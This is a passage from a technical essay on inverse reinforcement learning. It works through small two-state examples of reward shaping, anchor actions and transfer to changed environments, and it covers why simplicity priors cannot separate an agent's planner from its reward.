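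An observer who knows every optimal action in each state usually still can't work out how the agent would rank the suboptimal policies. Suppose the reward for *a* in state 1 of the original two-state world changes from 0 to −10. The optimal actions stay the same. But among the four policies that take a fixed action in each state, "always *a*" drops from second best to worst, as its value from state 0 falls from 2.41 to −23.5, while "always *b*" is still worth 0. Skalse and Abate prove that examples like this exist in every environment except those with a single state and two actions. Some observations do determine the ranking. For example, if all actions are optimal in all states, every policy must be equally good.

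This matters if someone wants to train another agent on the inferred reward, because training rarely finds a perfect policy. If it ends at a second-best policy, the observed behaviour doesn't show whether that policy is any good under the original agent's reward. With β at 5, a softmax agent would take *a* in state 1 about a third of the time if the action carried no penalty, but almost never if it carried a penalty of 10, so the observer could have learned from its behaviour whether *a* was heavily penalised. An agent that makes occasional mistakes is therefore more informative than a perfect one, as long as the observer models its mistakes correctly.

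### Fixing one action's reward

Economists got to much of this earlier. In the private-shock models that Rawat and Rust describe, a person's choice stays the same if all the Q-values in a state rise by the same amount. Only differences between Q-values show up in choices, and Hotz and Miller showed in 1993 how to calculate these from the choice probabilities. For a softmax agent the calculation is

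$$Q(s,a) - Q(s,b) = \frac{1}{\beta} \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(b \mid s)}$$

Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving in 2002 that only a shaping term remains unknown in these models. They also showed that assuming a known reward for one action in each state, called the anchor action, removes this term. The rest of the reward function is then unique.

Take the softmax agent with β = 5 in the original two-state world. It takes *a* in state 0 with probability 0.976 and *b* in state 1 with probability 0.684. By Hotz and Miller's formula, *a* leads by 0.742 in state 0 and *b* leads by 0.155 in state 1. Let *b* be the anchor in both states, with a reward of 0. Applying the softmax formula to the anchor gives

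$$V(s) = r(s,b) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,b)\, V(s') - \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(b \mid s)$$

The only unknown in these equations is now $V$. They are the value equations of an agent that always takes *b* and gets an extra reward of $-\frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(b \mid s)$, so they have exactly one solution, V(0) = 3.02 and V(1) = 2.30. Substituting these values into the earlier reward formula gives 1 for *a* in state 0 and 0 for *a* in state 1, which are the true rewards.

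Kang's example of an anchor action is replacing the engine, from Rust's 1987 study of when a bus company replaced its engines. This is a sensible choice because an outsider can find out what a new engine costs. The costs of keeping an old one running are harder to observe, and the economist wants to infer them.

What if the anchor is wrong? Suppose the observer of our softmax agent correctly assumes a reward of 0 for *b* in state 0, but assumes a reward of 1 for *b* in state 1, where the truth is 0. The method still produces a single answer:

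| State | Action | True reward | Inferred with the wrong anchor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | *a* | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0 | *b* | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | *a* | 0 | 0.77 |
| 1 | *b* | 0 | 1 |

The error has spread to both actions that weren't anchors, including the one in state 0, where the anchor was right. The observer now thinks that state 1 is the rewarding one. But the inferred rewards differ from the true rewards only by shaping, with $h$ of about (−1.07, −2.14), so they predict the agent's choice probabilities perfectly, and no amount of data on its choices would reveal the mistake. An error is mostly harmless only when every anchor is off by the same amount, because then all the inferred rewards are off by that amount too.

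Kang describes the anchor assumption as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. That is right if it means the model can still fit any softmax policy. But the reward of *b* in state 1 is a fact about the agent, and an observer who gets it wrong will get other rewards wrong too. I think it's better to treat an anchor as a claim that needs its own evidence, such as the price of an engine.

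Assuming that the reward depends only on the state narrows the set of possible rewards, and the data can contradict this assumption. Shaping usually changes the rewards of different actions by different amounts, so few shaped versions of a state reward are still state rewards. In the two-state world, the only ones that are differ from the original by a constant. But no state reward fits our softmax agent. Its lead of 0.742 for *a* in state 0 would require the value of state 1 to be about 2.06 higher than that of state 0, while its lead of 0.155 for *b* in state 1 would require the value of state 0 to be about 0.72 higher than that of state 1. Both can't be true, so an observer who assumed a state reward could discover that the assumption was false.

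Machine learning researchers have tried to learn the shaping term instead of ruling it out by assumption. In adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Fu and colleagues introduced in 2017, a classifier learns to distinguish the expert's transitions from those of a policy in training, while the policy learns to produce transitions that the classifier can't distinguish from the expert's. The classifier scores each transition by a reward $g(s)$ plus a shaping term, in the hope that training will separate the two. Kang shows that if training succeeds completely, the classifier can do no better than guess, so its score must equal log π(a | s), which the observer could have calculated directly from the expert's choices. Training can separate $g$ from the shaping term if the true reward depends only on the state, the transitions are deterministic and well enough connected, and training reaches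 its exact optimum, but the ambiguity remains if any of these conditions fails.

### States the agent never visits

So far we have assumed that the observer knows the policy in every state, but in practice people only see what an agent does in the states it reaches. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents with an entropy bonus and a fixed number of steps. They prove that a change to the reward leaves the probabilities of all the agent's trajectories the same if and only if the change consists of potential shaping plus arbitrary changes to the rewards of state-action pairs that the agent reaches with probability zero. This holds even when the states and actions are continuous.

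In theory this adds little, because a softmax agent takes every action some of the time. If it has no chance of reaching a state, no other policy could reach that state from the same starting point either. In practice, "probability zero" is too strict a condition. With β = 5, an agent takes an action whose Q-value is 5 below the best one about once in 70 billion choices, so no real set of demonstrations will include what happens after that action.

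The problem is worse for an optimal agent, since it may avoid states that it could easily reach. Suppose state 0 has a third action that leads to a new state, and we know all the other rewards in the two-state world. If the agent never takes this action, we learn that the action's Q-value is at most 2.84. This gives us an upper bound on the new state's value but no lower bound, so the state could be slightly disappointing or catastrophic.

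Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features, such as the distance and steepness of a route, so the observer only has to find the weights. A change in the weights is invisible exactly when it changes the reward in one of the invisible ways described above. With a few well-chosen features, there may be no such change, and the weights are then unique. But this too relies on an assumption, namely that the features include everything the agent cares about.

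### When the ambiguity is harmless

The remaining ambiguity is often harmless for a softmax agent. Shaping lowers the expected discounted reward of every policy by the same amount, the average of $h$ over the starting states. Redistribution doesn't change the expected discounted reward, and scaling multiplies it by a positive number. So none of the three changes affects how the reward ranks policies. Skalse and Abate prove the converse, so two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ by some combination of these three changes.

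An observer who infers any reward compatible with a softmax policy therefore gets the agent's ranking of all policies right. Someone who only wants to find a good policy, or to compare two imperfect ones, doesn't need to know which of these rewards is the true one. Getting β wrong doesn't change the ranking either, because it only rescales the inferred reward. If the agent is optimal instead, and the observer knows every best action, any compatible reward has the right optimal policies but may rank the others in the wrong order.

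We can check whether two rewards are equivalent in this sense by choosing any fixed policy and computing every action's advantage over it under each reward. Skalse and Abate show that these advantages are equal if and only if the rewards differ only by shaping and redistribution. In the two-state world, with "always *a*" as the fixed policy, the advantages of *b* are −0.67 in state 0 and +0.20 in state 1, both before and after shaping. Under the reward that penalizes *a* by 10 in state 1, they are +2.67 and +12.20. Dividing the advantages by their overall size also removes differences in scale. Skalse and Abate use the distance between the resulting values to bound how much an agent could lose by pursuing one reward instead of the other.

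Some questions can't be answered from behaviour even in the original environment, such as whether the agent would rather start in state 0 or state 1. Under the true reward, state 0 is worth 0.77 more than state 1. After shaping with $h$ = (5, 0), it is worth 4.23 less, but the agent behaves in exactly the same way. The agent never chooses where it starts, so its choices don't show which state it would prefer. For the same reason, an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether the agent is well off in some state or only doing the best it can in a bad one.

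All of these guarantees also require the inferred reward to be used with the same transition function $P$ and discount factor $\gamma$ as in the environment where the observer watched the agent. The formula for shaping contains $\gamma$, and redistribution preserves averages that depend on $P$, so if either changes, two rewards that led to the same behaviour can lead to different behaviour.

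## Using an inferred goal in a changed environment

People who infer a goal usually want to use it in a new environment. For example, an engineer might infer a driving goal from behaviour on a test track, then use it to control a car on city streets. Two rewards that explain the behaviour on the track equally well can lead to different actions in the city.

In the two-state world, shaping with $h$ = (0, 5) changed all four rewards but not the behaviour. Now suppose the probability that *b* leads from state 1 back to state 0 falls from 0.67 to 0.45, while the probability for *a* stays at 0.40.

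| Reward | Lead of *b* over *a* in state 1, original world | Lead of *b* over *a* in state 1, changed world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Shaped | 0.17 | −0.84 |

The true reward still favours *b*, but the shaped reward now favours *a*. The shaped reward for *b* in state 1 includes a term for the chance of ending up in state 1, where the potential is 5. With the old probability of 0.33, that term is 0.8 × 0.33 × 5 = 1.32. The probability is now 0.55, so the term should be 2.20. The old term is 0.88 too low, so in the changed world the shaped reward acts like the true reward with a penalty of 0.88 for taking *b* in state 1. For other potentials, the penalty is 0.176 × (h(1) − h(0)).

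An agent that starts in state 1 and follows the shaped reward here loses only about 0.13 of true value. But the original behaviour does not limit the potentials, so the penalty could be any number, positive or negative.

The shaped reward can fail in the changed world because it was averaged over next states in the original one. If the observer had kept it as $r(s,a,s')$, the potentials would cancel along every path in the changed world too. But the observer can't tell from behaviour in the original world which of the many $r(s,a,s')$ with the same averages is right.

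### Measuring the distance between rewards

Skalse and Abate measure how much two rewards disagree with a STARC distance, short for "standardised reward comparison". The calculation starts with a linear map $c$ that replaces each reward with a standard representative of all the rewards that differ from it by shaping and redistribution. One choice is the smallest such reward. Dividing by its length then removes differences in scale, and half the distance between the results is

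$$d(r_1,r_2)=\frac{1}{2}\left\|\frac{c(r_1)}{\|c(r_1)\|}-\frac{c(r_2)}{\|c(r_2)\|}\right\|$$

If a reward $r$ gives every policy the same value, $c(r)$ is zero and stays at zero. The distance between two rewards is 0 when they rank all policies in the same order, and reaches its maximum of 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

The distance also limits how much an agent can lose. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of a policy under $r_1$. If $r_2$ rates $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$, then switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ costs at most

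$$J_1(\pi_1)-J_1(\pi_2)\;\le\; U\,d(r_1,r_2)\,\big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi)-\min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big)$$

for some constant $U$ that doesn't depend on the rewards. Skalse and Abate also prove a matching lower bound, so a large distance means that some switch really is costly.

Since $c$ depends on the transition function and discount factor, two rewards can be at distance 0 in one environment and far apart in another. For example, if we use the Euclidean norm for the four rewards $r(s,a)$, the distance between the true and shaped rewards is 0 in the original two-state world and 0.47 in the changed one.

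### No guarantee, however small the change

Skalse and Abate prove four theorems about transfer. Theorem 52 covers any behavioural model whose predicted behaviour stays the same when reward is redistributed between next states, including all three standard models. If the new transition function differs from the old one at all, some pair of rewards leads to the same behaviour in the old environment but has different optimal policies in the new one. Theorem 53 adds that, for any observed behaviour, the rewards that fit it include pairs whose distance in the new environment is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1.

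Theorems 54 and 55 give the same conclusions for a change in the discount factor when shaping the reward doesn't change the behavioural model's output. They require only that, in at least one state, the choice of action affects where the agent goes next.

The results for transitions rely on rewards that may depend on the next state. If we only allow rewards of the form $r(s,a)$, there are exceptions, in which shaping in the old environment is also shaping in the new one. (A later section describes such pairs of environments.)

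It might seem that a reward learned in one environment should work almost as well in a nearly identical one. Skalse and Abate explain why it may not with a robot on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it goes straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any step to the right. Another gives −199 for a straight step right and 101 for a diagonal one. Both average to 1 for trying to move right, and if steps to the left get the opposite rewards, the two rewards also agree about every other action. Now let the chance of going straight rise from 1/3 to 0.34. The first reward still gives 1 for trying to move right, but the second gives

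$$0.34\times(-199)+0.66\times 101=-1$$

so the robot should now go left. An even smaller change would have the same effect if the rewards were larger.

A change in the discount factor has a similar effect. In another of their examples, an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at an intermediate state on the way. With a discount factor of 0.8, adding 0.8X to the reward for reaching the stop and subtracting X from the reward for leaving it doesn't change the detour's value. With a discount factor of 0.79, the same reward changes add 0.01X to the detour's value, which is 10 when X = 1,000 and −10 when X = −1,000.

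These are worst cases, and the rewards in them are odd. Few people would guess a reward that penalises straight steps about two hundred times as heavily as it weights going right, and favours diagonal steps about a hundred times as heavily. The theorems don't establish how likely an observer is to infer such a reward. Skalse and Abate suggest studying this by assuming that the true reward is probably simple and that the learning algorithm also looks for a simple reward. Under those assumptions, the relevant quantity is the distance between the simple rewards that fit the behaviour.

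Limiting the size of the rewards already brings back a guarantee. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study agents with an entropy bonus or a similar preference for randomness. Suppose the observer knows such an agent's policy exactly, and no two of the rewards under consideration are more than $D$ apart. A plan made with the inferred reward in the new environment then loses at most

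$$\frac{2}{\eta}\,D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}$$

Here $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between the shaping directions in the two environments, and η depends on how strongly the agent prefers randomness. The angle shrinks to zero as the transition functions approach each other. This is consistent with Theorem 53, which allows rewards of any size and measures losses relative to the range of possible values. In the two-state world, lowering the probability for *b* from 0.67 to 0.66 produces a penalty of 0.88 only if the potentials differ by 110, so ruling out potentials that large also rules out a penalty that large.

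### Watching the agent in two environments

If the observer can also watch the agent in the changed environment, they can rule out any reward that doesn't fit its behaviour in both environments. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows that two environments can be enough to determine a softmax agent's reward up to a constant.

Each environment gives an expression for the reward in terms of the agent's policy and its unknown values there. Since the reward is the same in both, we can set the two expressions equal:

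$$V_1(s)-\gamma_1\sum_{s'}P_1(s'\mid s,a)V_1(s')-V_2(s)+\gamma_2\sum_{s'}P_2(s'\mid s,a)V_2(s')=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(a\mid s)}{\pi_1(a\mid s)}$$

The observer knows the right side. This gives SA linear equations in 2S unknown values. One combination of the unknowns always stays free, because adding a constant to every reward changes neither policy. The best we can hope for is that nothing else is free, which is so exactly when

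$$\operatorname{rank}\big[\,E-\gamma_1P_1 \quad E-\gamma_2P_2\,\big]=2S-1$$

where $E$ is the matrix that copies each state's value to all of its actions. Cao and colleagues stated an equivalent condition that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into this rank test and proved that it is necessary as well as sufficient. They tried 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was 35, the required number, every time.

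The two versions of the two-state world pass the test, with a rank of 3. Suppose we watch the softmax agent with β = 5 in both.

| | Original world | Changed world |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of *a* in state 0 | 0.976 | 0.973 |
| Lead of *a* over *b* in state 0 | 0.742 | 0.717 |
| Probability of *b* in state 1 | 0.684 | 0.539 |
| Lead of *b* over *a* in state 1 | 0.155 | 0.031 |

Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the amounts by which state 0 is worth more than state 1 in the original and changed worlds. In each state, the difference between the two actions' rewards is the same in both worlds, so

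$$0.742+0.36D_1=0.717+0.36D_2, \qquad 0.155-0.216D_1=0.031-0.04D_2$$

The solution is $D_1 \approx 0.72$ and $D_2 \approx 0.79$. Substituting these values back, we find that the reward for *a* is 1 higher than the reward for *b* in state 0, and that the two actions have equal rewards in state 1. The policy formula then implies that the rewards in state 1 equal the reward for *b* in state 0. We've recovered the true reward up to a constant, without assuming the reward of any action.

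With more than two actions, there are usually more equations than unknowns, and they may have no solution. If they have none, either the agent's reward differed between the two environments or some other assumption is wrong.

### How different the environments must be

The rank test is only a yes-or-no test, and data are never exact. In the calculation above, an error of 0.01 in the lead of *b* in state 1, which is typical after about 2,000 visits to that state, shifts the estimate of $D_1$ by about 0.06, because solving the equations means dividing by 0.176. If the probability for *b* had only fallen from 0.67 to 0.66, the rank would still be 3, but the divisor would be 0.008 and the same error would shift $D_1$ by 1.25.

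Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) construct two environments in which inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour is unreliable. The agent wants to be in state 1, but its actions have no effect in one environment, and in the other, only one action in one state has a tiny effect. The two environments pass the rank test however small that effect is. But the agent's behaviour is so close to random that the opposite reward, which penalises being in state 1, explains it almost as well. In a third environment, where actions matter, a plan based on the opposite reward falls about 4.8 short of the best plan.

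They propose measuring the angle between the environments instead. For the two-state world, the rewards that fit the agent's behaviour in one environment form a plane, and those that fit its behaviour in the other form a second plane. The planes meet along a line, which consists of the true reward plus any constant. If the angle between the planes is small, a reward can be close to both of them and still far from the line. The angle is 6.8 degrees for the two versions of the world above, and 0.28 degrees if the probability for *b* falls only to 0.66.

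When there are more states, the relevant angle is the second of the "principal angles" between the two sets of shaping directions. (The first is always zero, because both sets include the constants.) Suppose an inferred reward rates the agent's behaviour in both environments as within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal. A plan made with it in any other environment is then within

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

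of optimal under the true reward. By this formula, the guarantee for the pair of worlds 0.28 degrees apart is nearly 600 times weaker than for the pair 6.8 degrees apart. The constant σ can also be tiny. For an agent with the usual entropy bonus, the bound grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), so it will often be too weak to use. In simulations on a windy grid, with one agent facing a north wind and the other an east wind, stronger winds made the angle larger, and the inferred rewards transferred better to a south wind.

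### Things the agent can't influence

Some parts of a reward stay hidden however many environments the observer uses. Suppose the state includes the weather, which the agent can't affect. Whether the agent loves or hates sunshine then makes no difference to its behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that whenever the state includes a variable like this, the observer can't identify the reward from any number of experts, even up to a constant.

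An observer can still predict the right policy in a new environment without identifying the reward. Rolland and colleagues also show that every reward that fits the behaviour in two environments leads to the right policy in a third exactly when watching the agent in the third would tell the observer nothing new about the reward. In a gridworld with random wind, observing four experts who had faced different wind patterns was enough to plan correctly for any other pattern, although the reward remained unidentified.

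Rolland and colleagues found the same in an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward. But two environments with small productivity shocks still determined how the firm would behave when the shocks were many times larger. When they also assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and investment, the weights became unique.

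The weather would matter again if the new environment let the agent influence it. An observer who had only watched farmers in open fields couldn't predict how they would set the lamps in a greenhouse.

### Choosing where to watch

An observer who can design the environments can learn a lot about even an optimal agent's reward. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed in 2016 that suitably chosen environments identify a state reward up to scale and an additive constant.

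To see how this can work, let the agent choose between staying in state $x$ forever and entering a lottery. The lottery puts it in its best state forever with probability $p$, and otherwise in its worst state. The agent switches from one option to the other when

$$R(x)=p\,R(\text{best})+(1-p)\,R(\text{worst})$$

Each choice shows whether the switching point lies above or below the current $p$, so we can halve the remaining range every time. Ten choices locate $R(x)$ to within about a thousandth of the distance from worst to best. A series of choices can therefore reveal the sizes of an optimal agent's preferences, even though each choice alone reveals little.

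More often the observer has a fixed list of possible environments and can collect only a few demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robotics lab that can easily change an object's mass or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. Their algorithm first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then repeatedly picks the environment where the agent's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

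After $n$ rounds, the loss in the worst of the listed environments is roughly proportional to $1/n$, and this rate doesn't depend on the length of the list. In environments outside the list, some error may remain however many rounds there are. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. But it assumes that the observer knows β and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

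Other agents are part of the environment too. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, consider rangers who want to learn what poachers want. If the patrols never change, the rangers only see how poachers respond to those patrols. In some games, no fixed patrol policy lets the rangers learn a good strategy, even with unlimited observation. Bergerault and colleagues give a method for varying the patrols to learn from the responses, and show that the remaining loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{K}$, where $K$ is the number of interactions. No method can improve on that rate in the hardest games.

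### Discount factors and deadlines

Two agents in a single environment can provide the same kind of information if they share a reward but differ in patience. The equations for two environments still apply, with $P_1=P_2$ and a different discount factor for each agent. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the differences between the actions' transition matrices have a combined rank of S − 1. The two-state world meets this condition.

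An agent with a deadline provides similar information by itself, because its planning horizon shortens as the deadline approaches. Suppose our softmax agent knows that the world ends after a fixed number of steps and that nothing has value afterwards. On its last step, it cares only about the immediate reward, so *a* leads by 1 in state 0 and neither action leads in state 1. One step earlier, *b* leads by 0.19 in state 1, which must come entirely from the higher value of being in state 0 on the last step. Together, these observations determine the reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove this for any number of states, provided that the agent could be in any state near the end and that its possible action sequences differ enough in how long they keep it in each state.

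All of this assumes that the observer knows how the agent discounts the future. Behaviour in one environment doesn't reveal this, because for any discount factor, some reward fits a softmax policy exactly. The agent that takes *b* in state 1 might do so to get back to state 0, or it might have a discount factor of zero and simply like taking *b*.

To identify the discount factor, we need to know that some preference has nothing to do with immediate rewards. Suppose we know that *b* pays 0 in both states and that *a* also pays 0 in state 1. The lead of 0.155 for *b* in state 1 must then come from the future. The anchor method of the previous section gives the difference between the states' values for any assumed γ, and here it is 0.671/(1 − 0.08γ). The discount factor must therefore satisfy

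$$0.155=0.27\,\gamma\times\frac{0.671}{1-0.08\,\gamma}$$

whose only solution is γ = 0.80. With $S$ states, an equation of this kind is a polynomial in γ of degree at most $S$, so it can have several solutions. And if *b* actually pays a little more than *a* in state 1, we will mistake some of the agent's liking for *b* for patience.

Inferring the reward is harder still when two agents share it but their discount factors are unknown. In the two-state world, the observer sees four probabilities but has five unknowns (three differences between rewards and two discount factors). Larger worlds can have more observed probabilities than unknowns, but as before, this doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

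### Predictions that don't depend on the choice of reward

Some changes are safe even if we have watched a softmax agent in only one environment and know its reward only up to shaping. Suppose the reward for taking *b* in state 1 falls by 0.3 and nothing else changes. Before the change, *b* leads *a* there by 0.17 under both the true reward and the shaped one, so both imply that an optimal planner would switch to *a*. More generally, adding any known amounts to the rewards leaves the shaping terms unchanged, so they still cancel. A tax that adds a fixed sum to the price of a car is a change of this kind, as long as it doesn't also affect how cars age or how their prices move. Removing an action is also safe.

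A percentage change is different because its effect depends on where zero is on the reward scale. If the reward for *a* shrinks by 10% in both states, the true reward drops by 0.10 in state 0 and doesn't change in state 1. The shaped reward drops by 0.38 in state 0 and rises by 0.26 in state 1, where it was negative, so the two rewards now describe different changes. The same problem arises if the agent gets a new action with a known reward, because the observer would have to shape that reward too but doesn't know the potentials.

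### Acting when several rewards remain

Most methods pick one reward that fits the behaviour and plan as though it were true. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the plan whose worst loss is smallest, where the worst case is taken over all the rewards that fit:

$$\min_{x}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathcal{L}(r,x)$$

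Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards that fit, and $\mathcal{L}(r,x)$ is the loss from choosing $x$ if $r$ is the true reward.

In the changed two-state world, suppose the observer's best guess is the original reward, but the observer can't rule out shaping with potentials up to 5 apart. Taking *b* in state 1 might then carry a hidden bonus or penalty of up to 0.88. Starting from state 1, a planner that always takes *a* there could lose up to 3.1, and one that always takes *b* could lose up to 2.9. Taking *b* about half the time reduces the worst possible loss to 1.5.

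Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the data for the task. If it is too high, the observer needs more data or must accept a weaker guarantee. They also show that if the task is to report a single reward, the safest one may not fit the behaviour, because it can lie in the middle of the rewards that fit without being one of them. A drawback of this approach is that a bizarre reward has as much influence as a plausible one. Without some limit on the rewards, the worst case may be equally bad for every choice.

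Another approach is to fix the reward by assumption and concentrate on estimating it well. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) assume that the observer knows the average reward in each state under some chosen policy, which generalises the anchor action. The obvious method estimates the reward in the old environment and then plans with it in the new one, so errors in the estimated reward carry into the plan. Hao and colleagues solve both problems together, which removes the direct effect of one kind of error, though other estimation errors remain. With unlimited data, the two methods give the same answer.

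That answer depends on the anchor being correct. In the previous section, an observer who wrongly assumed a reward of 1 for *b* in state 1 still predicted the softmax agent's choices perfectly. In the changed world, the same inferred reward implies that the agent will take *b* in state 1 about 75% of the time, but it actually does so 54% of the time.

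## Inferring the goal when the agent's way of planning is unknown

The methods described so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its goal and world model into actions, whether by always taking a best action or by following a softmax. People do neither reliably. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. We know that people tend to underestimate how long a task will take, so we wouldn't conclude that the student wanted to lose sleep and then be late. But an observer who assumes a softmax treats mistakes as random, and so can't tell whether the student underestimated the work, or overestimated it and hoped to finish even later.

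The planner is the function that takes a reward (and a world model) and returns a policy. It includes the agent's errors and biases. An observer who doesn't know the planner has to infer both the planner and the reward from one policy.

### Many planners, one policy

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that the observer knows the environment and the agent's exact policy, so watching for longer would teach the observer nothing. A planner-reward pair is compatible with the policy if the planner turns that reward into that policy.

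Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof is that a planner can ignore the reward and always return the observed policy. So behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward.

The agent in the two-state world that takes *a* in state 0 and *b* in state 1 could be any of the following.

| Planner | Reward | Best plan for that reward |
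| --- | --- | --- |
| Plans optimally | 1 for *a* in state 0 | *a* in state 0, *b* in state 1 |
| Ignores the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for *a* in state 0 and for *b* in state 1 | *a* in state 0, *b* in state 1 |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for *a* in state 0 and for *b* in state 1 | *b* in state 0, *a* in state 1 |
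| Minimises discounted reward | −1 for *a* in state 0 | *b* in state 0, anything in state 1 |

The three middle rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. Someone who tried to help the agent by maximising the reward in either of the last two rows would never take *a* in state 0, so the agent would get nothing. A helper who maximised the reward in the third row would only copy the agent, which seems harmless unless the environment changes. If *b*'s chance of leading from state 1 back to state 0 fell from 0.67 to 0.20, the agent would do better to switch to *a* there, but the helper would still choose *b*. Starting from state 1, the agent would lose 0.61 through that mistake.

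In the previous section, watching the agent in a second environment was enough to recover the reward, but only because the observer knew the planner. An agent that minimises −r behaves like one that maximises r in every environment, so an observer who does not know the planner cannot tell them apart, however many environments are used.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues that limits how well the observer can do by choosing a cautious policy, one meant to do reasonably well under every reward. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, and let $M$ be the largest loss, relative to the best policy, that any policy can suffer under any reward. Then every policy loses at least $M/2$ under some reward. To see why, take a reward $r$ under which the best policy beats some bad policy by $M$. Under $r$, any policy is either at least $M/2$ below the best one or at least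 $M/2$ above the bad one. In the second case, the bad policy beats it by at least $M/2$ under $-r$. In the two-state world $M$ is 10, so every policy loses at least 5 under some reward.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When many theories fit their data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. They define the complexity $K$ of an object as its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it.

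Take any planner $p$ and reward $r$ that are compatible with the policy π. A program that outputs the pair needs only a short addition to output the policy, because it can apply the planner to the reward. A program that outputs the policy also needs only a short addition to output a degenerate pair. For example, it can attach a reward of zero to a planner that always returns π. So for some small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$,

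$$K(\text{degenerate pair}) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_2 \;\le\; K(p,r) + c_1 + c_2$$

Since this holds for every compatible pair, the degenerate pairs are within a constant of the simplest one. The negated pair is even easier to construct, because two minus signs are enough to turn a planner that maximises $r$ into one that minimises −r.

The constants depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the true planner and reward, and everything else takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a "reasonable" language, one in which the additions are short. This seems fair for ordinary languages, where code to find the action with the highest reward takes a few lines.

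Measuring running time as well as length doesn't help much. A planner that ignores the reward takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy planner is slower because it runs the policy once for every action it compares, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that it can avoid these repeated runs if it can read the reward's source code. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but not a mixture that ignores the reward in some states and is greedy in others.

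### Is the true pair more complex?

The inequality still allows a simplicity prior to favour the true pair strongly. Such a prior typically gives an object of complexity $K$ a weight of $2^{-K}$, so if the degenerate pairs were ten bits more complex than the true pair, each would have about a thousandth of the true pair's weight. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, and they present it as a conjecture.

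They support it with the details that a reasonable account of human bias must include. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A good account must include that this is a bias, how strong it is, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine, while a degenerate pair doesn't have to classify anything. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument, so a description of behaviour doesn't seem to include which parts of it are rational. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour without finding one.

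These arguments are weaker than the theorem. The behaviour is itself complex, so the true pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate it. If people's brains contain something like a goal and a procedure for pursuing it, the shortest program for their behaviour might contain them too. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, since they need that program plus a wrapper. The construction also seems to prove too much. A physicist could replace the laws of nature with the single law that this exact history happens, and few people take that as a reason to distrust simplicity in physics.

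One reply is that the ambiguity is often harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares two physical theories that make exactly the same predictions. No data can ever change their relative probability, but we can use either one for prediction. If we plan to act on a reward, however, it matters which one we use.

The negated pair is also hard to dismiss for being more complex. If the two minus signs add five bits to its description, it has 1/32 of the true pair's weight, which is a lot for a hypothesis that would lead us to choose the worst possible plan. The obvious remedy is to assume that people don't try to do as badly as they can. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, because it concerns what counts as approximately rational and doesn't follow from the observations. They argue that people must share many such assumptions, since we often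 agree about what others want. So even if the conjecture is false, we still need a normative assumption to exclude the negated pair with confidence.

### Looking inside the agent

The theorem covers only what can be learned from a policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider a poker player, Alice, who holds a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. Either explanation accounts for her call, though the two goals are exact opposites.

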